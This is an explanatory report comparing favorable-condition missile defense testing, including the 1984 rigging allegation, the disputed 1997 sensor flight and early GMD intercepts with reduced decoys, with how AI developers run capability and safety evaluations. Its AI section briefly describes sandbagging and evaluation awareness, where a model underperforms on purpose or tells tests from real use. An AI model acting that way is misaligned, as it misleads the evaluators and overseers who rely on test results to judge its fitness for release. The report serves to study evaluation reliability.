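# Scripted and favorable-condition testing in US missile defense and in AI evaluations

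## What intercept tests and AI evaluations measure, and what makes a test favorable

In a scripted test, planners set the timing, target and course of events in advance and share them with the people or machines being tested. A favorable condition is any feature of a test that makes the sponsor's desired result more likely than it would be in real use. Both terms describe much of US missile defense testing. They are also relevant to how companies evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models, because in both fields the organization that builds the product also sets most of the test conditions.

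The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is a US system of interceptors in Alaska and California meant to stop a few long-range missiles in space. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency builds and tests the system. The agency and its predecessor flew 20 interception tests in the 25 years after 1999. The interceptor destroyed its target in 11 of them, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel drawn mostly from universities and national laboratories.

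### From launch to collision

An intercontinental ballistic missile, one with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, flies under power only during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when its engines leave a bright plume. After the last engine stops, the missile releases its warhead and everything coasts through space. This midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, where the air starts to slow the falling objects, and lasts less than a minute.

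A defender can try to intercept a missile in any of the three phases. In the boost phase, an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air must typically be launched within about 500 kilometers of the intercept point and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. In the terminal phase, an interceptor can protect only a limited area, such as one city or one base. Midcourse interception leaves enough time to cover a whole country from two sites. The US midcourse system has 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

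If an enemy launched a missile, radars near the launching country and infrared sensors on satellites would detect it within a minute. When its engines stopped, the missile would release the warhead along with any decoys, the spent upper stage and scraps of insulation. Engineers call this group the threat cloud. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain would track the cloud, fire-control computers would predict its path, and operators would launch one or more interceptors toward a point ahead of it.

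Each interceptor is a three-stage rocket that reaches about 7.2 kilometers per second and then releases a kill vehicle, which steers itself into the warhead and destroys it by collision. The kill vehicle is 1.4 meters long and carries an infrared sensor, a computer and small thrusters. If a suitable radar is in position, it examines the cloud of objects for the one most like a warhead. Ground stations radio the result to the kill vehicle, though current kill vehicles can make only limited use of such data. About a minute before impact, the kill vehicle's own sensor detects the objects. The computer compares their appearance with stored predictions and selects one, and the thrusters push the vehicle into its path. *Countermeasures*, a study by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), an advocacy group critical of the program, estimates the closing speed at roughly 10 kilometers per second.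 Radar and satellite sensors then look for signs that the target broke up. The satellite sensors detect the flash of a collision but are not designed to distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed decoy.

For nearly all of that last minute, the kill vehicle's sensor registers objects only as points of light. Its detector is a grid of 256 by 256 elements, and the image of a distant object falls on one or a few of them, so the computer can measure the object's brightness and how it fluctuates, but not its shape. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, assumes a field of view one degree wide. Each element would then cover about 68 millionths of a radian, and an object two meters across would fill a single element at a distance of 29 kilometers, which is three seconds before impact at 10 kilometers per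 second.

The kill vehicle can first make out the objects' shapes a few seconds before impact, according to the American Physical Society, or one to two seconds before, according to Wright. Either estimate leaves too little time to switch to another object. Wright considers an advanced design that can accelerate sideways at four times the acceleration of gravity. It could shift its path by about 20 meters in one second (½ × 39 m/s² × (1 s)²) and about 180 meters in three. The objects in the cloud may be hundreds of meters or several kilometers apart.

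### Why light decoys work in space

The difficulty for the defense is discrimination, which means telling the warhead from decoys and debris. At a distance r from the center of the Earth, gravity accelerates every object by GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the object's own mass. Air decelerates an object by ρv²CA/2m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, C a drag coefficient that depends on its shape, A its cross-section and m its mass. A balloon has a large cross-section and almost no mass, so air slows it much more than it slows a heavy warhead. In space there is almost no air, so the balloon and the warhead follow the same path, which makes them hard to tell apart.

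The atmosphere eventually strips light decoys away from the warhead, but the American Physical Society estimates that this happens only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. GMD's kill vehicles cannot intercept a warhead that low. In 2000 the program was aiming for a minimum interception altitude of 130 kilometers.

Decoys may weigh only a few kilograms each, so one missile can carry many. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an attacker can build replicas of the warhead, give every decoy a slightly different appearance so that the warhead doesn't stand out, or disguise the warhead as a decoy, for example by putting it inside a balloon and releasing it among empty balloons. This last method, known as anti-simulation, is cheap and leaves the defense with no fixed appearance to look for. The group worked through a case with two nuclear warheads, 500 indistinguishable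 decoys and 250 interceptors. Even if every interceptor hits a different object, the defense reaches just under half of the objects and has just under a one-in-four chance of stopping both warheads.

It is harder to say how closely this matches a real attack. Countermeasures are decoys, disguises and anything else an attacker adds or changes to defeat the defense. The 2000 study inferred which ones a new missile power could build; its analysis was "based on thinking, because observing is not possible." US intelligence had judged in 1999 that such countries could have simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles, which supports the inference. According to the American Physical Society, US intelligence now judges that North Korea has probably developed some, although North Korea has not demonstrated them on a long-range missile. These critics are not wholly independent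 of one another, because a co-chair of the American Physical Society's panel is also affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### Types of test, and who runs them

Engineers who know the hardware run developmental tests to learn whether a design works and to find its faults, and they simplify whatever they are not studying. An operational test is meant to show whether ordinary users can make a system work in realistic conditions. Federal law, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, describes it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions," and a glossary from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, specifies "typical military users." Some tests are both developmental and operational, including several missile defense ground tests in fiscal 2025.

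The Missile Defense Agency develops GMD and plans its flight tests. Boeing integrates the system, Northrop Grumman makes the booster rockets, and RTX, formerly Raytheon, makes the kill vehicle. Since 2002 the agency has been allowed to depart from the Pentagon's usual acquisition process so that it can field equipment sooner.

Congress tried long before that to make weapons testing independent of development. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and the armed services were ordered to assign such tests to commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's operational test office. The office reviews the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan, observes some of the tests and reports on the results. It can also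 reject a plan, as it did in December 2024 for lack of flight-test resources, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the missile defense chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2025. In the same chapter, the office repeats a complaint it has made since fiscal 2022 that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than for operational realism.

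The third party is GAO, the audit office of Congress, which since 2002 has had to report every year on the Missile Defense Agency's progress toward its own goals. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2023) found that the agency had missed its annual goals for deliveries and testing. GAO runs no flight tests, and the operational test office depends heavily on flights that the agency designs. Outside physicists have even less information and rely on published reports, briefings and the occasional video.

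That public record has recently shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (Scanlon, 2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025, but the total number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, keeps copies of the annual reports.

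### Evaluations of AI models

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Typically, evaluators give the model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report the share it completes correctly. A safety evaluation tests whether a model, or the safeguards around it, will behave acceptably. For example, it may test whether the model declines to help a user build a weapon, or whether a filter withstands attempts to trick it. Both kinds of result depend on how the test is run as well as on the model. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance through better instructions, tools, computing time or extra training. Scores can also be too low because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model or its developer. A model may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use,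 whether or not it says so.

Developers run most of these evaluations themselves, for practical as well as commercial reasons. They have the model first, and they need results during training to decide what to change. They can also test the model with its safeguards switched off, and they are reluctant to give outsiders an unreleased product. Outside testers generally work with the access and time that a developer grants them. Developers hope for a high score in mathematics, which helps sell a model, but a low score on a test of assistance with biological weapons, which helps clear it for release. Weak elicitation lowers both scores, so the same feature of a test may be favorable in one evaluation and unfavorable in another.

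### Five kinds of favorable condition

The conditions that make a wanted result more likely fall into five groups. The AI entries below describe typical forms of each condition, not particular incidents.

| Condition | In interception tests | In AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge | Engineers load reference data, the predicted appearance of each target object, into the defense before the test. | The test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. |
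| An easy target | The decoys look quite unlike the mock warhead to the kill vehicle's sensor, as Wright documents. | The harmful requests in a safety test use blunt wording that any filter would catch. |
| Added aids | In the first successful interception, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor to the target's vicinity, according to CSIS. | Testers supply hints or specially written software that ordinary users would not have. |
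| Chosen procedure | Planners timed every successful interception so that the sun lit the target against a dark background, as the American Physical Society reports. | The developer allows many attempts at each task and counts the best. |
| Selective reporting | The Missile Defense Agency counts as a success a 2006 flight in which a glancing blow did not destroy the warhead. | The developer publishes the benchmarks on which its model leads and omits the rest. |

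Some of the missile entries are better supported than others. The agency disclosed that the 2006 intercept was a glancing blow and rated the flight a "hit" but not a "warhead kill," so the dispute is about how to count the test, not about concealment. The entry on geometry, which also belongs under chosen procedure, relies more on inference. Wright concludes from a picture taken by the kill vehicle's sensor in a 2001 test that the target missile released its objects roughly in a line toward the approaching kill vehicle, which kept them all inside the sensor's narrow field of view. Wright thinks other tests probably used the same arrangement, but the Pentagon has not published the objects' positions.

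Reference data is the hardest of these conditions to judge, because some advance knowledge is legitimate. A real defense would also use predictions about enemy warheads, drawn from intelligence. A test is favorable because its predictions are more accurate, since the same side supplies both the target and its description. In an attack, the enemy controls what the objects look like. AI benchmarks raise a similar problem, because it is legitimate to train a model on mathematics before a mathematics test but not on the test's answers.

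The number of attempts allowed can make a test easier or harder than real use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts fail independently, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time. That figure overstates the model's usefulness unless the user can recognize the right answer among the ten. Missile defense tests are usually harder than the war plan in this one respect. Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, but only one GMD test has used more than one interceptor, and it used two. If each interceptor succeeded at the rate seen in testing, 11 of 20 flights, and failures were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 96 percent of the time. But independence is a large assumption because, as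 the American Physical Society points out, extra interceptors do not help when all of them share a design flaw or when none of them can pick out the warhead.

### Learning and readiness

In both fields, the question is what one can conclude from a success under such conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes a system's effectiveness from confidence, which describes how well testing has established that effectiveness. The national missile defense of 2000, GMD's forerunner, reportedly had to be 95 percent effective against a small attack, with 95 percent confidence. A system exactly that effective would repel n mock attacks in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent when n reaches 59. To meet the requirement by flight tests alone, the program would have needed 59 successes without a failure. GMD tests cost $200 million to $300 million each. Even 59 successes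 would be evidence only about attacks that resembled the tests, and running more tests adds little if they do not approximate real conditions.

Simple tests are still useful. According to Wright, the main purpose of the GMD flights was to show that a kill vehicle could guide itself to a warhead and hit it. Leaving out difficult decoys makes sense for that purpose, because a miss among decoys could mean either that the guidance failed or that the vehicle couldn't tell the warhead from the decoys. AI developers have the same reason to try a model on short, clean tasks before long, messy ones. Failure in an easy test is also informative, because a system that fails it would rarely have done better in a harder one.

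The dispute begins when a sponsor offers a test result as proof of readiness. In 2000, "technological readiness" was one of the Clinton administration's criteria for deciding whether to start deploying the national missile defense system, and the Pentagon was to judge it largely on three interception attempts. Some supporters conceded that these attempts would not measure performance against countermeasures, but argued that if the basic technology worked, the country should deploy a first stage and improve it later. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that before deploying, the United States should show that the complete system could cope with countermeasures, "first on paper and then on the test range," because the defense has to commit itself to hardware years ahead and the attacker can then design countermeasures against that hardware. An AI developer makes a similar inference when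 it offers a benchmark score as evidence that a model can do a professional's job, or a clean safety test as evidence that it is fit for release.

DOT&E reports that GMD "has demonstrated the capability" to defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, given the support of the full set of sensors. The American Physical Society's panel, which knew of an earlier version of that finding, concluded that nobody has shown the system to be reliably effective, even in carefully scripted tests. Both statements can be true, because a system can demonstrate a capability under stated conditions without being shown to work reliably. Neither statement establishes how often GMD would succeed in a real attack. DOT&E also holds that nobody can fully assess the effectiveness of the wider missile defense system without an end-to-end simulation, a project from which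 the Missile Defense Agency withdrew funding in fiscal 2024.

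## Two early disputes over test honesty: the 1984 interception and the 1997 sensor flight

Before the first GMD interception attempts in 1999, critics had already accused the Pentagon or its contractors of dishonesty over two missile defense tests: the Army's first collision with a mock warhead, in 1984, and the flight of a prototype sensor in 1997. The accusations mixed three kinds of conduct. A program fakes a result when it reports something that did not happen, such as a collision it staged with explosives. It eases a test when it makes a real event more likely, for example by making the target brighter. It describes a result generously when it overstates a real event. Flight records can settle a charge of faking. Judging easing also requires knowing what the program changed and whom it told, and judging a description requires comparing it with the data.

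### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Until the 1980s, US missile defense interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they couldn't steer precisely enough to destroy a missile any other way. In 1977 the Army set up a task force to try destroying a warhead by collision alone. According to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by the Army missile defense command's historical office, each test began with a target missile launched from Vandenberg in California. About 20 minutes later, after radar at Kwajalein Atoll in the central Pacific had detected the target, the Army launched the interceptor from the atoll. The kill vehicle weighed more than a ton and found the target with an infrared sensor. Just before impact it unfurled a net of spokes four meters across to widen the area that could hit the target.

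The Army tried four times to intercept a target in 1983 and 1984. The first three attempts failed, two because of hardware and one reportedly because of software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* (2007). On June 10, 1984, the fourth interceptor hit its target at a combined speed of more than six kilometers per second. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles, the year before, and the program treated this one success as evidence that non-nuclear interceptors could work.

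In August 1993 the New York Times, quoting four former Reagan administration officials, reported that the program had rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials described a campaign to make the Soviet Union spend tens of billions of dollars on a response, and said the false information had also reached Congress. The program had allegedly put a radio beacon on the target and a receiver on the interceptor. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Defense Secretary Les Aspin had ordered an investigation. Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate as well.

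Former officials disputed the story at once. *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, collected their objections. Frank Gaffney, who had served in Reagan's Pentagon, said that the interceptor carried no receiver and that the beacon's signal was too weak to guide it. Daniel Graham, a retired general and an early advocate of missile defense, said that homing on a radio signal would have required a different guidance system. That system would have had to work perfectly on its first flight, and many engineers at Lockheed, the contractor, would have had to take part in the fraud.

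GAO confirmed part of the story but rejected the central charge. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union, hoping to influence arms control talks. If the interceptor narrowly missed in either of the first two tests, the Pentagon would make the miss look like a hit. The target carried explosives for this purpose, according to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), but the interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test.

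GAO's analysis of the fourth test supported the Army's account. The interceptor hit the target, and the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed it. Some of the deception hardware was still on the target but did not affect the interceptor. The target also carried a radar beacon, which ground crews used to track it for safety. As Gaffney had said, the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon's signal, and records showed that the infrared sensor guided the final maneuvers.

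A deception program had therefore existed, as the anonymous officials said, but it did not produce the hit, as they claimed. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary in 1984, was also wrong when he denied the allegation, arguing that there was no reason to deceive Moscow, which "knew what we were doing."

GAO also found that the Pentagon had made the target more visible in the infrared because it was unsure how well the sensor would perform. The infrared energy reaching a sensor from a distant object is proportional to I/r², where I is the object's brightness and r its distance, so a sensor that needs a minimum signal S first detects the object at a distance proportional to √(I/S). Doubling the target's brightness would therefore lengthen the detection range by about 41 percent and give the kill vehicle more time to steer.

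GAO judged this change reasonable, and it probably was for an experiment meant to show that a kill vehicle could steer itself into a target at all. But according to GAO, the target was supposed to be representative of Soviet warheads. A test against a target brightened to suit the sensor was weaker evidence that the sensor could find a real warhead.

The Pentagon did not tell Congress about the deception plan or the brighter target. GAO still concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the test. That conclusion is fair about whether a collision took place but less convincing about what Congress understood, because members deciding whether to fund SDI did not know that the target had been made easier for the sensor to detect. Pryor said after the report that he was still convinced the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception. In 2007, the Army's historians quoted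 GAO's finding about the beacon as vindication but did not mention the deception plan or the brighter target.

### Disputed claims about seven later tests

Before the rigging allegation, GAO had criticized how SDI officials described other tests. The SDI office claimed success in five of seven interceptor tests between 1990 and 1992, but GAO reported in September 1992 that the office had "inaccurately described some results of four of the seven tests" (quoted in Environment Hawaii's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman*, 1993). The newsletter went further, saying the office had lied to Congress in at least one case. Aviation Week (1992) reported that SDI officials disputed most of GAO's allegations.

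Accurate figures can also give a misleading impression, because each flight has several objectives and interception is only one of them. The Navy's Lightweight Exoatmospheric Projectile, a small kill vehicle, hit its target in one of five attempts between 1992 and 1995. The Navy still counted 18 of 22 primary objectives as achieved, or 82 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Army's successor to the Homing Overlay Experiment hit once in four attempts in 1991 and 1992, and officials counted half of its objectives as met. These scores may be useful to engineers, who need to know which parts worked, but they are a poor guide to how often the interceptor hit its target.

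### The sensor flight of June 1997

The second dispute was about software. In the 1990s Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build a kill vehicle for national missile defense, and Boeing's subcontractor TRW was writing the program that would pick out the warhead. GAO examined the first flight of Boeing's sensor, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), in two reports published in February 2002. A rocket carried the sensor past a mock warhead and eight decoys, a mixture of balloons and light replicas of the warhead. The flight did not include an intercept attempt. The sensor sent its measurements to the ground, where Boeing processed them. TRW's software then compared the signals with reference data and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

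Program officials called the flight an early experiment, meant to test whether the sensor worked in space and to collect data. They added the test of TRW's software shortly before launch, when some of the tools for analyzing the results did not yet exist. The automatic tracking software was not ready either, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects in the data by hand.

An obstruction in the flow of cooling gas left the sensor's detectors 20 to 30 percent hotter than planned, and a noisy power supply produced signals that looked like objects. The false alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. Boeing had known of the cooling and power supply problems before the flight and had decided not to hold the sensor to most of its performance requirements. Experts GAO hired from Utah State University calculated that the extra heat shortened the detection range by only about 7 percent, and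 they blamed most of the false alarms on the power supply. They did not study whether the faults made it harder to tell the warhead from the decoys.

Boeing reported that the sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds. TRW based its claim of success on about one-third of those signals. The contractors had a technical reason for leaving out most of the early signals. The sensor's temperature was still fluctuating, which interrupted the signals, and each long interruption would have made the software drop every object and start again.

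The omission of the last few seconds is harder to explain. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had dismissed, alleged that the company left them out because the software had picked a decoy as the target. A Pentagon review team said the objects were leaving the sensor's field of view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped using the data several seconds before the objects began to leave. Boeing said the images blurred as the sensor flew past, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for the target. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred data.

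In April 1998 the contractors submitted an analysis that included several of the missing seconds, during which the software raised the rank of one decoy but still placed the mock warhead first. The analysis did not cover the whole flight, so GAO could not tell whether the software would have ranked another object first in the part left out. Schwartz's allegation is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. In December 1997 the contractors had warned the program office that if the decoy's rank rose again in the interception attempt then planned for Boeing's kill vehicle, the software could choose the decoy as its target. TRW changed the model that generated the reference data, and with the new predictions the software selected the mock warhead. The change may have been an ordinary correction, but because the engineers made it after observing the objects, a correct choice on the same data is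 weak evidence that they could predict the appearance of objects they had never seen.

### The Schwartz lawsuit and two reviews

Schwartz's complaint began before the flight and at first concerned a different piece of software. TRW hired her in September 1995, and she helped evaluate a planned addition called the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from a series of noisy measurements, and TRW hoped to use one to extract more identifying features from each object's signal. In February 1996 Schwartz told the company that the filter could not do this and demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. TRW dropped the filter that October, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and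 memory to run it. Schwartz later extended the suit to the main software and to TRW's reports on IFT-1A.

To decide whether to join the case, the Justice Department relied mainly on two technical reviews. Nichols Research, a contractor already helping the program office monitor Boeing, tested TRW's software on simulated warheads and decoys. The software met Boeing's requirements in nearly all of the 48 cases, but Nichols had given it perfect reference data in every case and attributed the good result to a relatively simple simulated threat. GAO found that Nichols never ran the software on the signals from the flight. The company's engineers had the raw signals and estimated that the work would take two weeks once they had some further information, but Nichols cited limited resources.

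A Defense Department investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group it had used since 1988. Five scientists from Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Aerospace Corporation had two months for the review. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions, ran it on data from the flight and got essentially the same results as TRW. They judged the software well designed but fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the reference data did not closely match the real objects.

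The team started from signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, covering the same third of the total, and did not check the raw data. It built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. Its agreement with TRW is good evidence that, on the data TRW supplied, the software did what TRW reported, but that agreement could not show whether the selection was fair or the processing correct. A team member defended the approach by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data.

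In March 1999 the Justice Department declined to join the suit. It had considered the two reviews and a letter from the Army command that managed the contract. The command argued that a research contract of this type required only the contractor's "best efforts," so TRW's bills were not false claims. That argument concerns TRW's liability, not whether its software worked. Schwartz was still pursuing the case without the department's help when GAO reported in 2002.

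### Postol's critique

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the case in a letter to the White House in May 2000. A technical attachment, *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, examines whether anything in the fluctuating points of light that the sensor recorded was unique to the warhead. A warhead that wobbled regularly would brighten and dim at a steady rate, which would appear as a spike in a plot of its signal strength at each frequency. Postol found no spike for any of the nine objects in the review team's plots. When he scaled the warhead's signal to the brightness of the others, it looked much like theirs.

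This left two distinguishing features, the warhead's brightness and the ratio of its brightness in two infrared bands. Both change as an object turns, and an attacker could alter both by changing the warhead's coating. Postol argued that the warhead stood out only in certain intervals, when it was the brightest object, and that the analysts had chosen those intervals. He compared this to rolling dice, discarding every throw except double ones and then claiming to predict double ones. He called the affair a "highly orchestrated scientific hoax" and suspected that the program later removed difficult decoys from its tests to hide the weakness. Program officials gave GAO a different explanation.

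Postol's physical argument is stronger than his accusation of fraud. The defense can identify a warhead by its brightness only if it can predict how bright the warhead will be. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably differ in the infrared, but that the differences may not yet be predictable. TRW's software could therefore have identified the warhead correctly in 1997 and still have failed in an attack. To show a hoax, Postol would have needed evidence that the contractors knew their result was false, and the choice of intervals alone does not establish that.

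### GAO's verdict and the Pentagon's reply

GAO concluded that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the main results and limitations to the office that managed their work, in documents spread over more than seven months.

| Date | What the contractors put in writing |
|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | The sensor detected the objects, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys. |
| August 22, 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent," but it ran too hot, its power supply was noisy and it gave many false alarms. |
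| December 11, 1997 | The sensor was less likely to detect real objects than expected, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, and the software had raised the rank of one object late in the flight. |
| April 1, 1998 | TRW had used about one-third of the signals and had cut the reference data to match. A module meant to fill gaps in the signals had not worked as designed. |

Program officials and Nichols said that the contractors had told them all of this in person in late August 1997, but neither the officials nor the contractors could produce a record of it. The project office did not report the problems to others in the Pentagon, so senior officials may not have known how much of the data the claim of success was based on.

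GAO mainly criticized the contractors for calling the test a "success" and the sensor "excellent" without defining either term, which made readers more likely to misunderstand the results. Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that would have produced any useful data at such temperatures, but a reader would not guess from "excellent" that the sensor had run too hot. Boeing also reported that the sensor had detected the targets at 107 percent of the required range. But the requirement was to reach that range while meeting set levels for detection probability and false alarms. The false alarms were far over the limit, and Boeing's chief scientist acknowledged that the flight could not establish the detection probability accurately.

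GAO did not rerun TRW's software because it lacked the staff and computers, and it wrote that it could not attest to TRW's claims. The Los Angeles Times was less careful in *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, which reported that GAO had found no fraud and that the kill vehicle could not distinguish the mock warhead from decoys. GAO reported no fraud, but its question was about disclosure. On the warhead, it had said only that nobody had independently verified TRW's result. TRW also overstated GAO's findings when it cited the report as showing that the company had not manipulated key data.

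The Pentagon formally concurred with GAO's findings, then told reporters that they no longer mattered. Rick Lehner, a program spokesman, said that the Boeing and TRW hardware "hasn't been part of this program for more than four years." By GAO's account, Boeing selected Raytheon's kill vehicle only after becoming the program's lead contractor in April 1998, and the Pentagon kept paying for Boeing's own design as a backup until mid-2000. Lehner's stronger point was that Raytheon's design had a different sensor and different software, so the faults of 1997 were not evidence against it. But the new hardware still needed accurate predictions, because GMD also relies on reference data.

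## The first interception attempts, 1999 to 2002: known targets and easy decoys

Between October 1999 and December 2002 the program tried eight times to destroy a mock warhead in space and succeeded five times. The Pentagon numbered these attempts Integrated Flight Test 3 (IFT-3) to IFT-10 because the earlier numbers belonged to fly-by tests, which carried a sensor past a group of objects without trying to hit one. The table mostly follows Wright's 2019 reconstruction. The entry for IFT-10 also draws on *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021), a list Lewis and Grego compiled for the American Physical Society's panel.

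| Test | Date | Result | Balloons released with the mock warhead | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFT-3 | October 2, 1999 | Hit | One, 2.2 m across | |
| IFT-4 | January 18, 2000 | Miss | One, 2.2 m | Infrared sensors did not cool |
| IFT-5 | July 7, 2000 | Miss | One, 2.2 m, not properly inflated | Kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket |
| IFT-6 | July 14, 2001 | Hit | One, 1.7 m | |
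| IFT-7 | December 3, 2001 | Hit | One, 1.7 m | |
| IFT-8 | March 15, 2002 | Hit | One, 1.7 m; two, 0.6 m | |
| IFT-9 | October 14, 2002 | Hit | One, 1.7 m; two, 0.6 m | |
| IFT-10 | December 11, 2002 | Miss | Not reported | Kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket |

Decoys caused none of the three failures. In IFT-4 a blocked cooling line left the infrared sensors too warm, and the kill vehicle reportedly missed by about 30 meters. In IFT-5 and IFT-10 it did not separate from its rocket. The kill vehicle reached the target with working sensors in five flights, and each time it hit the warhead rather than a balloon. Those hits are stronger evidence that it could tell warheads from decoys if the objects looked alike and the designers knew little about them beforehand.

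### Matching objects to a description

GAO's reports on the 1997 sensor flight give the most detailed public account of how a kill vehicle chooses its target. *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8* (Wright and Gronlund, 2002) uses that account to explain the later tests.

Engineers first predicted how each object would look to the sensor throughout the approach. The infrared signal from an object in space combines the heat it emits with the radiation it reflects from the Sun and the Earth. Its temperature depends on its shape, surface coating and time in sunlight. A cone looks different from the side than from the front, and a tumbling object flickers. The engineers therefore had to know each object's construction, motion and path, the direction of the kill vehicle's approach and the time of day. They knew all of this because the program had chosen it. The predictions might not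 have held for a flight on another path or at another hour.

The engineers loaded these predictions, the reference data, into the kill vehicle. During the flight, its sensor measured the brightness of each point of light in one visible and two infrared wavelength bands and recorded how the brightness fluctuated. The software compared these measurements with the predictions for the same moment and looked for a unique match to the warhead. This method selects the object that best fits the predictions, whether or not it is a warhead, so it works only if the predictions are right and no other object fits them equally well.

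In the Union of Concerned Scientists study *Countermeasures*, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) compared a test against known targets to telling someone that the warhead is red and the decoys are blue, showing them one of each, and asking them to point to the warhead. They considered such tests a necessary step in development. But in an attack, the defender might distinguish the two colors perfectly and still not know which object to shoot at.

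Tests of an earlier Army interceptor, ERIS, had shown that an interception could depend on accurate predictions. In January 1991 ERIS hit a mock warhead tethered to two balloons. Engineers had programmed it to pick its target from the three objects by their relative positions. In March 1992 it used infrared signatures recorded on the first flight to tell a warhead from a single balloon. The balloon was farther from the warhead than expected, and the interceptor missed by several meters.

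In IFT-5 the balloon again surprised the program, because it did not inflate properly. A television crew was filming Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the director of the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, when he heard the news. "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," he said, and he called this a problem for the system that the program had not foreseen. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the flight did not show how serious the problem was. It might have been minor, since a badly inflated balloon could still have looked quite unlike the warhead. But the program could not reliably predict how even its own balloon would look.

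Pentagon officials defended the use of reference data by saying they hoped to have similar information about real enemy missiles, according to Boese's *Interceptor Collides With Target, Fourth Hit for Missile Defense* in Arms Control Today. This hope was reasonable for an enemy that often tests its missiles in view of American sensors. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001) replied in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* that the countries the system was meant to stop would not flight-test extensively, so the United States would probably know little about their warheads or decoys.

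### The decoys that the program dropped

The program originally planned harder tests. According to GAO, the first two interception attempts were to use the same nine objects as the fly-by tests: a mock warhead, three light replicas of a warhead, and five balloons in three sizes. The planned decoys were reduced to three balloons in 1998 and to one in July 1999, Boese reported in *Next U.S. Missile Defense Test To Have Three Decoys*.

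The large balloon that remained was one of the easiest objects to tell from the warhead. Wright and Gronlund compared the objects' brightness using figures from the Phase One Engineering Team's review of TRW's software. The large balloon was about six times as bright as the mock warhead. This figure is approximate because it compares the middle of the predicted range for each object in a single infrared band. The upper stage of the target missile, which also drifted nearby, was about three times as bright as the mock warhead, and the small balloons were between a third and half as bright. The program left out of the interception tests the medium balloons, which were about as bright as the warhead, and the cone-shaped replicas, which could flicker much as a tumbling warhead does.

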